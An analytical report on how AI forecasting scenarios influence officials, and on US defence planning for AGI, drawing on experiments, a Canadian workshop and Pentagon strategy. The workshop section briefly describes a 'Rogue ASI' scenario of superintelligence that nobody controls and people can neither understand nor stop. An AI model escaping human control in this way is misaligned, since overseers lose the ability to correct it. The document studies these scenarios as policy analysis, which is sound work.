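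Experts who spent a morning on one scenario shifted their judgements in its direction. At the second workshop, hosted by a seaport, they changed 288 of 404 judgements. Overall, 47 per cent of the changes favoured the investment being judged, but the share was 63 per cent for investments the group had found useful in its scenario and 31 per cent for those it had found wasteful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent overall, partly because someone already certain cannot become more so.

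The effect is real but moderate, and the design may exaggerate it. The experts had just told their colleagues which investments were useful, and some may have wanted to stay consistent. There was also no comparison group that spent the morning on something else. The experiment shows that a scenario can change what people want to do, but the subjects recommended investments and did not estimate how likely their scenario was, so it is unclear whether they believed it would come true.

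Seeing all the scenarios, by contrast, barely affected confidence at the seaport. The experts changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent at the end. Experts did become less inclined to make firm spending commitments. The third workshop offered 27 experts four ways of investing, from building a fixed list of projects to setting aside funds and choosing later. The share of answers favouring the fixed list fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

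Phadnis and colleagues summarise two older experiments on students that gave contradictory results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast things such as a company's market share and give a range around each figure. After working with several scenarios they widened their ranges, which means they had become less sure. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students for forecasts fifty years ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. Only the second experiment had a control group, and the business students knew more about what they were forecasting, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

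A single vivid scenario may make readers more confident in the future it describes, because it gives reasons only for that future and following it step by step makes that future easy to imagine. A contrasting set may make them less confident, because the reasons that make one story believable count against the others, and a reader who finds three incompatible futures convincing has grounds to doubt all of them. The experiments only partly support this explanation, since the freight experts did not lose confidence and some of the psychology students gained it.

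If the explanation is right, the stories have to differ on the point the reader is unsure about. The two endings of *AI 2027* offer no contrast to a minister who wants to know when to expect AGI, because they differ mainly in whether people keep control. The minister would get that contrast from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will take decades to change how organisations work. After reading it alongside *AI 2027*, the minister might be no surer of the date but might prefer a contract the ministry can cancel to one that runs for ten years.

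### What a number does

Officials usually receive forecasts in words such as "likely" or "a real possibility", and many intelligence agencies prefer this to numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood in its products. The usual worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, and that a decision-maker will then act too boldly and stop asking questions.

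*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received them in words, and more open to gathering further information first. If that holds for AI, a minister who hears that a rival has "a 30 per cent chance" of having a particular AI capability by 2028 may act more cautiously than one who hears that the rival "could well" have it by then.

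One possible reason is that vague words leave out the probability of success. Friedman and colleagues cite General Stanley McChrystal, who asked President Obama in 2009 for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan and said that this offered "the best prospect for success". That could have meant a 70 per cent chance or a 15 per cent one, and Obama needed to know which. An adviser who says that a crash programme is the country's best chance of reaching AGI first also leaves out how likely it is to succeed.

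When respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, answering with a number made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating to begin with. So an agency that told all its analysts to write percentages might help its ministers but also send them worse estimates. Friedman and colleagues think training may correct this.

A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), measured officials' overconfidence using over 63,000 estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They took the survey as part of their courses at four defence colleges, in the United States, Canada and Norway and at NATO. When they said a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of the officials would have done better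 if they had made every judgement with less certainty.

The officials were especially prone to false positives, giving too much credit to claims that turned out to be untrue. Friedman suggests that this tendency may explain several mistakes that scholars usually treat separately, such as inflating threats and overestimating the chance that the status quo will change. A forecast of superintelligence within a few years predicts both a threat and a change to the status quo, so officials with this tendency would probably believe it too firmly. This is an inference, since Friedman studied judgement in general and not beliefs about AI.

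By contrast, an earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which Friedman describes, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious. Those forecasts were finished judgements from an intelligence office, whereas Friedman's survey recorded quick intuitions. Officials may therefore be more overconfident in their first reactions to a scenario than in assessments their agency has reviewed. A civil servant who hears about *AI 2027* in conversation is closer to Friedman's subjects than to the Canadian analysts, and the same may be true of ministers.

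Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. He recommends that intelligence agencies avoid single-outcome forecasts and make analysts consider several hypotheses each time, which would replace a single scenario with a set.

His results help address a common doubt about whether findings from students or the general public apply to officials. Findings on overconfidence seem to apply. The officials did about as badly as people who took the same survey online, and worse than the volunteers in a large forecasting project, whose predictions made with 95 per cent confidence came true about 85 per cent of the time. Officials may still respond to stories differently from the public, because they know more about their own field, they have colleagues who will challenge them, and some of them hear a frightening scenario every week.

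### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament was well suited to test whether good arguments reliably change beliefs about AI. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The questions concerned long-term dangers, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

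Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the experts and superforecasters did not reach the shared answer the organisers had hoped their combined knowledge and skill would produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. That result gives no clear reason to believe one group over the other, and because the questions were short-term, it is little evidence of who is right about the rest of the century.

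The tournament suggests that people with settled views on such subjects are hard to persuade, as were the freight experts who had been certain from the start. It provides much less evidence about readers without settled views, who include many officials. Participants also heard arguments from both sides over several months, whereas someone who reads a scenario on a flight gets one side for an afternoon.

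### Playing inside a premise

Officials take part in tabletop exercises more often than in experiments, and an exercise can hold their attention for a whole day. To play, they also have to accept a premise that they might dispute in a discussion.

In introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say who took part in the exercises behind it, or whether the participants' expectations changed. They do say that painting the whole picture helped them see that a possibility was "more or less likely" than they had thought. This may be true, since working through a story can reveal an obstacle or a route that its writer had missed. But Tversky and Kahneman got professional forecasters to overestimate how likely a chain of events was by making it vivid, and a scenario's writers spend far longer with it than any reader. The exercises also do not independently support the story, because they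 helped to produce it.

Exercises can explore a premise without claiming it is probable. At RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote a paper on five hard national security problems that AGI would create, treating AGI as a "what-if" without guessing whether it would arrive in a few years, in a few decades or never. When an interviewer asked Mitre for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said he did not know, but he still thought it prudent to prepare because the consequences would be so large. He also wanted military cyber operators to experiment with the newest models, which would give them direct evidence that no tabletop exercise can provide.

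### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, ran an unusually well-documented exercise, a full-day workshop in Ottawa held with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI 2027* appeared eight days later, so the published story cannot have influenced the discussion, although *Situational Awareness* had been out for nine months.

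*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers chose their scenarios. They combined five possible speeds of AI progress with two levels of human control and three assumptions about how many companies or states would be leading AI development. This gave 30 possible futures for 2030, from which they chose five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
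| AI Stall | Hardly better than in 2025 | Its users |
| Precarious Precipice | Much better, but short of AGI | Mostly its users |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Several companies, or two rival states |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | One company or state |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | Nobody |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they concentrated on extreme futures because these are harder to deal with and governments neglect them. They left out a future in which AI stops at AGI because they expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. They included two kinds of controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers hope for it, even though they called human control of superintelligence highly unlikely.

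Three of the five scenarios used in Ottawa, and five of the seven group discussions in the report, assumed superintelligence by 2030. The scenarios differed widely on who would control AI but only slightly on how fast it would develop. A participant who arrived unsure about the speed would have spent most of the day hearing about the fastest case.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not report measuring what participants believed before and after. Their summary shows what people said once they had accepted a premise. The groups that discussed a single controllable superintelligence considered the same technology under different owners. With the United States in control, participants debated whether it might solve all of humanity's problems, but also feared a nuclear strike by a rival or a military coup. With China in control, they named no benefits, and some said it would mean the end of the world.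 Because the technology was the same, the difference must come largely from what participants already thought of the two countries.

The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. As a recommendation, this can be defended even by someone who doesn't think the fast futures are likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance would be too large to ignore, given what is at stake. An exercise like this can expose gaps in preparation, but the day's discussions give no reason to think the chance is higher. The organisers had written superintelligence into the background paper beforehand, and the players would have said much the same things whether it was five years away or impossible.

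An exercise can do something similar for a government. Officials may discover that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, or that two departments each expect the other to act. These discoveries are valuable however unlikely the scenario is. Claims about how the AI would behave are less reliable, because they come from the scenario's premise. The group that discussed a rogue superintelligence concluded that events would move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions", but its scenario had already described a machine that people could neither understand nor stop.

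The odds also matter when a government decides how much to spend. Suppose a measure would prevent $100 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived by 2030 and would otherwise be useless. It is worth up to $5 billion if the chance is 5 per cent and up to $50 billion if the chance is 50 per cent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may have to carry out, as soon as possible, both measures that help in most futures, such as better cyber defences, and measures that help in only one, such as citizen defence brigades against a rogue AI. They call the cost of acting now relatively modest compared with the risks. That is easy to accept for cyber defences, but for the brigades a finance ministry would want to know how likely a rogue AI is, and it could not get that probability from the exercise.

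### Turning an exercise into an experiment

None of the experiments described so far gave officials an AI scenario and measured the effect on their beliefs. Tversky and Kahneman studied wars and floods, Phadnis and colleagues studied freight, and the experiments on national security professionals tested how they handle probability. Each supports part of the claim that a vivid AI scenario could make officials expect AGI sooner. Only a direct test would show whether this happens and how large the change is.

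An exercise like the one in Ottawa could run this test with little extra work. Before sending out the background paper, the organisers would privately ask each participant to estimate the chance of AGI by 2030. They would then randomly assign participants to discussion groups and ask again at the end of the day. If the group that discussed a stall and the group that discussed superintelligence started with similar estimates but ended far apart, the scenarios would be the likely cause. Asking a third time some weeks later would show whether the change lasted. Phadnis and colleagues did not test this in their work on freight either.

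The questions should cover decisions as well as dates. An official might come to expect AGI three years sooner and still want the same budget, or keep the same date and ask for a more flexible contract, as the freight experts did. Another group could read a slow scenario alongside the fast one, to test whether contrasting scenarios make people less certain.

Numbers of participants are the main difficulty. Suppose that officials' estimates vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that reading the scenario raises the average by 10 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, comparing two groups once, the standard formula gives the number needed in each:

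*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 10)² ≈ 141

The simplest version would need 282 officials. Two groups of 15, about the size of the Ottawa workshop, would reliably detect only a change of around 31 percentage points or more, such as from 20 per cent to 51. Asking the same people before and after would somewhat reduce the number of officials needed, because each person's starting point accounts for part of the variation.

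Officials are harder to recruit than students, but Friedman recruited far more than 282 of them through defence colleges. Participation was above 90 per cent in most of his groups, and in return the officials learned how biased their own judgements were. The same colleges could give a morning class two AI scenarios instead of one. Their students are mostly officers at about the rank of colonel and civilians on leave from ministries, so the results would show how a scenario affects some of the people who will later write a cabinet's briefings, but not how the cabinet itself would react.

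## How beliefs about AI enter military planning

Some of the officers who study at those defence colleges go on to write military plans. A belief about AI must then pass through several offices before it changes what a force buys or does. A published forecast can enter at any stage, but officials are more likely to catch a mistaken forecast early in the process than late.

### From a threat to a purchase

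Suppose intelligence analysts see a 40 per cent chance that by 2030 a rival's cyber forces will have AI agents that can break into a well-defended military network without human help. The table shows how this invented belief would pass through a defence ministry.

| Step | What officials write | How a published forecast could enter | Who might catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | The rival may have such agents by 2030 | Analysts start from its date | Other agencies with their own sources |
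| Planning assumption | The rival has such agents in 2030 | Planners borrow its account of an attack | Commanders who ask what happens if the assumption is wrong |
| Requirement | Our networks must expel an intruder within ten minutes | Staff copy the speed of the attack from it | Engineers who know what is feasible |
| Budget line | $2 billion over five years | Officials quote it to show urgency | The budget office and the legislature |
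| Fielding | Units install the new software by 2030 | Managers cut testing to meet its date | Testers and users |

The 40 per cent probability is lost at the second step, when planners adopt a planning assumption, which is a statement about the future that the plan treats as true. They need such assumptions because they have to decide which attacks to design a defence against. Careful planners record the original odds beside the assumption, along with the evidence that would make them abandon it. Otherwise the officials who write the requirement will read only that the rival has the agents in 2030.

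The later checks can be strict, but they mostly concern the equipment. Although testers may find that the new software takes an hour to expel an intruder instead of ten minutes, their tests can't show whether the rival's agents exist. A budget office may ask whether $1.5 billion would buy the same protection, but it will usually accept the intelligence agencies' account of the threat.

An underestimate is even harder to catch. If the analysts had written that such agents were unlikely before 2040, the planners would probably have left them out, and there would be no requirement or budget line for anyone to question.

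A minister can also skip most of these steps by ordering the armed forces to adopt a technology quickly and leaving staff to work out its uses. American leaders often did this in 2026.

### The threat assessment

American intelligence agencies publish a joint assessment of threats every year. When Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the latest one to the Senate on 18 March 2026, she called China "the most capable competitor" in AI (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She also said that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, and would probably make cyberattacks faster and more effective. She cited China's progress and the observed use of AI, but no published forecast. She did not mention AGI or give a date for any AI capability.

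Gabbard was much more precise about missiles than about AI. U.S. intelligence agencies expected the number of missiles that could threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts can estimate such numbers from factories, test launches and past production, but they have no comparable way to measure a rival's progress towards AGI. A planner who needs a date for advanced AI will not find one in Gabbard's statement, and may take one from a company or a published scenario instead.

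AI has become much more prominent in US intelligence agencies' threat assessments. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies described AI in 2024 as a tool for propaganda and surveillance, and discussed its hypothetical use in developing new chemical weapons. In 2025 they described a Chinese strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". By 2026 they treated AI as a force affecting nearly every other threat. *AI 2027* was published between the last two editions, but in the same period models improved and armies used AI in wars, so the change is poor evidence that the scenario had any influence.

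The latest assessment still includes the 2030 date, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Beijing set that date in its 2017 plan as the deadline for its ambition to lead in AI. It is a goal and not evidence of what Chinese systems will be able to do that year, but a hurried reader could easily turn it into a planning assumption that China will lead by 2030.

Claims can also become stronger when they are retold. Gabbard told the senators that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions. Defense One reported this as a "China-run" operation, although her opening statement did not name a country. A planner who relied on the article would have taken an example of what criminals or spies can do with AI as evidence of China's actions.

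### Orders to hurry

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. He wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and that this transformation was a race. He relied on the speed at which American companies were improving their models, which he said were getting "smarter and more robust every day", but he gave no measurements of their progress or any rival's. In the public text, he cited no forecast and did not mention AGI.

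The phrase "over the next decade" is vague enough that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could accept it. One might expect AGI in 2027, while another might expect it in 2050 but think existing models are already useful to an army.

Hegseth's orders call for the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Seven leading projects had six months to show initial results to users. One gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

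The strategy names two sources of money, the large budget law that Congress passed in 2025 and a reserve held back from other programmes, but gives no sums. The Cipher Brief complained that "the budget did not follow" the announcement. Future funding for each AI project is supposed to depend mainly on how much people use it and how much it contributes to their missions. Contribution to missions is a far more useful measure than usage, because people may use a tool heavily without noticing its mistakes.

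The strategy's most important planning assumption, which Hegseth told the department to accept, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether this is true depends on how close rivals are to fielding something better and how badly an imperfect model would fail, and he estimated neither. A three-month delay for testing does little harm if a rival is two years behind, but may do a great deal if the rival is about to attack. The answer also depends on the task, since a mistake in a travel claim is easier to correct than a mistake in choosing a target.

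The same assumption weakens the check at the fielding step. Hegseth listed testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. He had some reason to be impatient, since many of the national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology also blamed slow procurement for holding AI back. The 30-day rule also spares the department from having to predict what models will be able to do, because it covers whatever companies release. But 30 days may not be long enough to find out what a new model does badly.

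The assumption passes down the hierarchy. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* takes part of its authority from Hegseth's strategy. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink uses it to tell leaders to dismantle barriers and says that carrying out the strategy "is not optional". An officer further down can report that a model does not work, but is in a poor position to ask whether the whole department is right to hurry.

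### The president's memorandum

President Trump gave broader orders on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He justified them partly on the grounds that competitors had kept developing and deploying military AI while earlier administrations slowed its adoption with bureaucracy. He cited no forecast, did not mention AGI and did not say when AI would gain any particular capability.

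All the near-term dates are deadlines for officials. By 3 September, Hegseth had to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which he must review every year as AI changes. By 3 October, the armed forces and intelligence agencies had to change their buying procedures so they could quickly get the most advanced models from several companies.

The memorandum comes closest to a forecast when it orders new computing capacity. Trump gave his advisers 90 days to draw up a plan for secure AI computing centres that can run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The order makes most sense if future military models continue to need very large amounts of computing power. If smaller models are sufficient, some of the centres may prove unnecessary. The plan depends on money that Congress has not yet approved.

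Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum moves American policy toward speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a shift toward caution in the memorandum and an executive order from the same week. They disagree partly because Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with the Biden policy it replaced, while Klare compares it with the freedom Trump had first given AI companies.

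Trump wants the best models available "without delay", but he has also ordered a test range and standard methods for testing AI, and required systems to be reliable and controllable. If officials carry out these orders, they will restore some of the checking that Hegseth's strategy puts at risk. Trump has also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, which could improve the threat assessment that the other steps depend on.

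Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum have, or at least provide for, classified annexes. Those annexes could include a forecast, so the public texts show only that officials could publicly justify these orders without one.

### A committee for AGI

Congress has made forecasts of AGI an official part of American defence planning. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of Congress's annual defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess how far rivals might pursue it.

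The committee also has to write a policy for adopting and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist. It must consider how commanders could override these systems and estimate what money, staff and infrastructure the systems would need. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part will be public. The committee will dissolve at the end of that year.

Congress did not name a forecast, assume a date for AGI or define the term, so the committee would benefit from agreeing on a definition at its first meeting.

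No public evidence connects the committee to a particular scenario. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025, nearly four months after *AI 2027* came out (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill set the same deadline as the act for establishing the committee, 1 April 2026. The timing is consistent with influence from the scenario, but equally with influence from the June House hearing, where several members had expressed worry about superintelligence. Lobbying also played a part in the act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the committee in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

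The committee may matter little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. It might therefore meet just three or four times before it reports. Its senior members are busy and may hand the work to subordinates, who would have less power to settle disputes. As of 30 June 2026, there was no public evidence of whether the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a briefing on his plans.

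Basumallik and colleagues also warn that Congress may have allowed too much time for assessing AI models, given how fast AI is advancing. Another Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to finish assessing the major systems already in use. Under the 30-day rule, the department could replace the model inside such a system several times before the first assessment is complete. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a powerful tool used by a few dozen planners might escape assessment.

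Congress was still negotiating the act for fiscal 2027 in July 2026. The drafts included provisions on autonomous weapons, rivals' capabilities and the purchase of AI. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June, apparently for this act, would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer set up a permanent group to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI. Such a group could give planners better information than press reports and scenarios do. But its staff would have an incentive to find progress, because the group exists to track it. People whose jobs don't depend on the group should therefore check its work.

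### Forecasts as contingencies

In their RAND review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI much as they treat a possible war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare responses to such events without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. CNAS, a Washington think tank, takes the same approach in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when it will arrive.

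Sarma and colleagues then separate measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that are useful only if it arrives at certain times. Technical experts in government, good facilities for testing AI and a system for tracking its progress are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A government that sets strict safety rules for the next two years is assuming that AGI is near, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

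For security, they recommend that governments plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines and act as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability. It is too late to prepare once a model that can help design a pathogen is in wide use. If the danger comes later than expected, the government has only built its testing facilities early.

They are less sure that this argument holds for everything. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on a present one, and badly designed rules can hold back defensive uses of AI or protect large companies from smaller ones. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. An official who considers only the worst case could also justify almost any expense.

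#### Triggers

Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI largely automating more than half of AI research.

Either event would be hard to observe. A two-week project takes about 80 hours, and METR considers its measurements of task length unreliable above 16 hours. The AI companies hold most of the evidence on how far they have automated their research, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private or present it favourably. A government that adopted these triggers would first have to pay for better tests and get access to the companies' data.

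Later in the review, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People also argue about what a threshold means once a system has crossed it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want officials to use the indicators for regular reassessment, without promising a particular response.

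A trigger that only requires officials to reassess is rather weak, since they can reassess and do nothing. A sensible compromise would be to require them to hold a review within, say, 30 days and publish their decision, while leaving the decision itself open. This would make the event harder to ignore without forcing anyone to build a weapon because of a test score.

Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with changes in AI. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Yet the threat assessment is annual, as are the AI policy reviews that Trump's memorandum requires of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews.

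#### Who wrote the advice

Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND review. These companies have an interest in how governments see AI, and a model trained on the public debate may repeat whatever is most common in it, including the scenarios. But readers can follow and test the arguments behind the review's advice, so the advice's origin matters less than it would for an estimate of when AGI will arrive that came without supporting arguments.

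A scenario's author can reach planners by giving feedback on other research. The RAND review's acknowledgements list Kokotajlo among those who gave feedback, along with Narayanan, the best-known critic of fast scenarios. RAND advises much of the American defence establishment, so both men's ideas could reach planners who have read neither of them. The review endorses no date, which suggests that neither man's view prevailed.

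### When a contingency hardens

One objection to this advice is that officials may come to treat a contingency as a fact. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at one in five and sets up a small office to plan for it. Officers get used to seeing AGI in the office's exercises. To keep its funding, the office must show that the danger is serious, so its briefings stress the evidence for an early date. Companies start offering equipment for the 2030 case. A few years later, officials cite the office's plan to justify requirements, and the one-in-five estimate no longer appears anywhere.

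No public evidence shows that this has happened with AGI. The American steering committee would be a natural place to watch for it, because Congress wants the committee to consider AGI as a possibility and to set measurable goals for the Pentagon's budget, and both would appear in the same report.

Armed forces keep plans for many wars they do not expect to fight, and an unused plan costs little. The risk grows when a contingency gets permanent staff, regular funding and suppliers who depend on it. A ministry can lower the risk by stating the scenario's estimated odds and the date of that estimate at the top of every plan, and by having the same people plan for slower AI progress. It can also close the planning office after a fixed period unless someone makes a new argument for keeping it. Congress has done something similar by setting the steering committee's mandate to end after 2027.

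Planners can also come to take slow AI progress for granted. A plan for 2035 that does not mention AGI assumes that AGI will not exist by then, and nobody has to defend that assumption because nobody wrote it down. An official who worries about overestimating AI should therefore want the slow-progress case written down too, with its estimated probability and the conditions under which planners would abandon it.

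Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office before he joined RAND, warns against building a strategy around one danger. A crash programme to build AGI might provoke China into racing, and a moratorium might let China take the lead. A ministry that plans for only one of these dangers in effect assumes the other will not arise.

### A ship that takes ten years

Large weapon programmes often take about a decade from approval to first use, which is longer than many forecasts of the time left until AGI. Suppose a navy approves a new class of frigate in 2027, fixes the design in 2031 and receives the first ship in 2037. It has seen three forecast dates for AGI: 2028 from Metaculus' easier question, 2032 from the American national security practitioners and 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. These forecasts refer to different kinds of AI, so they are used together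 here only as an illustration.

If AGI arrives in 2028, the navy has three years to change the design before finalizing it. If AGI arrives in 2050, the first ship will be 13 years old and probably due for new electronics anyway. Arrival in 2032 is the most awkward, because the navy will have just finalized the design and will not receive a ship for another five years. It must then either pay for expensive changes or build a ship it knows is out of date.

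Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 has little operational importance. That is true for this frigate, since both years fall before 2031, but the difference between 2028 and 2032 matters a great deal because 2031 falls between them. A navy should therefore compare any forecast with the dates of decisions it can't easily reverse.

Some purchases make sense whichever date is right.

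| Purchase | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare power, cooling and space for computers | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Software that the navy can replace without rebuilding the ship | Useful | Most useful, as the design is already fixed | Useful |
| Staff and a range for testing AI at sea | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Well-organised data from existing ships | Useful | Useful | Useful |
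| An AI command system fixed in 2027 | Out of date by 2037 | Out of date by 2037 | Probably out of date by 2037 |
| A ship without quarters for a full crew | May pay off | A gamble | Probably a costly mistake |

The first four make sense even if AGI never arrives, because ordinary software and computers will also change before 2037. Two of them already have support in Washington for reasons unrelated to AGI. Hegseth wants systems whose parts the armed forces can replace as fast as companies improve them, and Trump has ordered a test range for AI.

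Whether to include crew quarters is a harder choice. Suppose leaving them out would save $600 million across the class, but adding them later would cost $3 billion if AI can't run the ships by 2037. The saving exceeds the expected cost only if the chance of having to add them is below 20 per cent (600 ÷ 3,000), so the navy would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that AI will be able to run the ships by then.

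The navy could also install extra cables and controls so that AI can take over more of the work later. If they cost $200 million now and would avoid a $2 billion refit later, they are worth buying as long as the chance that AI will be able to run the ships is above 10 per cent.

An admiral who expects AGI in 2032 might put that chance at 60 per cent, and one who expects it in 2050 might put it at 20 per cent, but both should install the cables and keep the quarters. A better forecast would change their decision only if it moved the chance above 80 per cent or below 10. Even then, it would have to be about AI that can run a warship in a storm, with damaged sensors and an enemy jamming its communications, which none of the three groups forecast.

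## The risk of trusting one's own systems too much

A navy that builds a ship without quarters for a full crew is relying on its AI to work. Armed forces take smaller risks of the same kind when they shorten a test, or reassign analysts because software seems to have replaced them. If the AI is less capable than they think, they may not find out until they use it against an enemy.

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters uses AI to propose 500 targets a day, and tests suggest that 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong. Twenty analysts check the list and catch 80 per cent of the errors, so two bad targets a day get through. The commander then decides that such an accurate tool hardly needs checking and keeps only five analysts. They have a quarter of the time for each target and catch 30 per cent of the errors, so seven bad targets a day get through. Later the enemy sets out decoys, and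 the tool's error rate doubles. If the analysts still catch the same share of errors, 14 bad targets a day get through, compared with four if all twenty analysts had stayed.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Twenty analysts | Five analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in the tests | 2 | 7 |
| 4%, with enemy decoys | 4 | 14 |

Cutting the analysts does more harm than the decoys do, and the two together multiply the errors by seven. In peacetime the commander would see only a faster process and a smaller payroll, but experienced analysts are hard to replace once the war has started.

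Errors can also rise without staff cuts, because automation bias leads the same twenty people to accept more of the tool's mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for the headquarters, a better tool would help less than its test score suggests, because the analysts would check it less carefully.

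### Who follows bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each played ten real ones. In most of these, participants gave an answer, saw an adviser's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

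Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on how much they had heard about AI, knew about it and had used it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, while those who know a little think they understand it but can't yet see its limits.

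The differences are modest, and the top of the curve is based on only the 25 participants who answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants had identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than tossing a coin, so many of them were probably sensible to take advice.

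How thoroughly the AI had been tested mattered little to participants, which is a more worrying result for a ministry in a hurry. They were less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer for a thoroughly tested AI than for one still in testing. Users who pay so little attention to test results won't be much more careful with a new, half-tested system.

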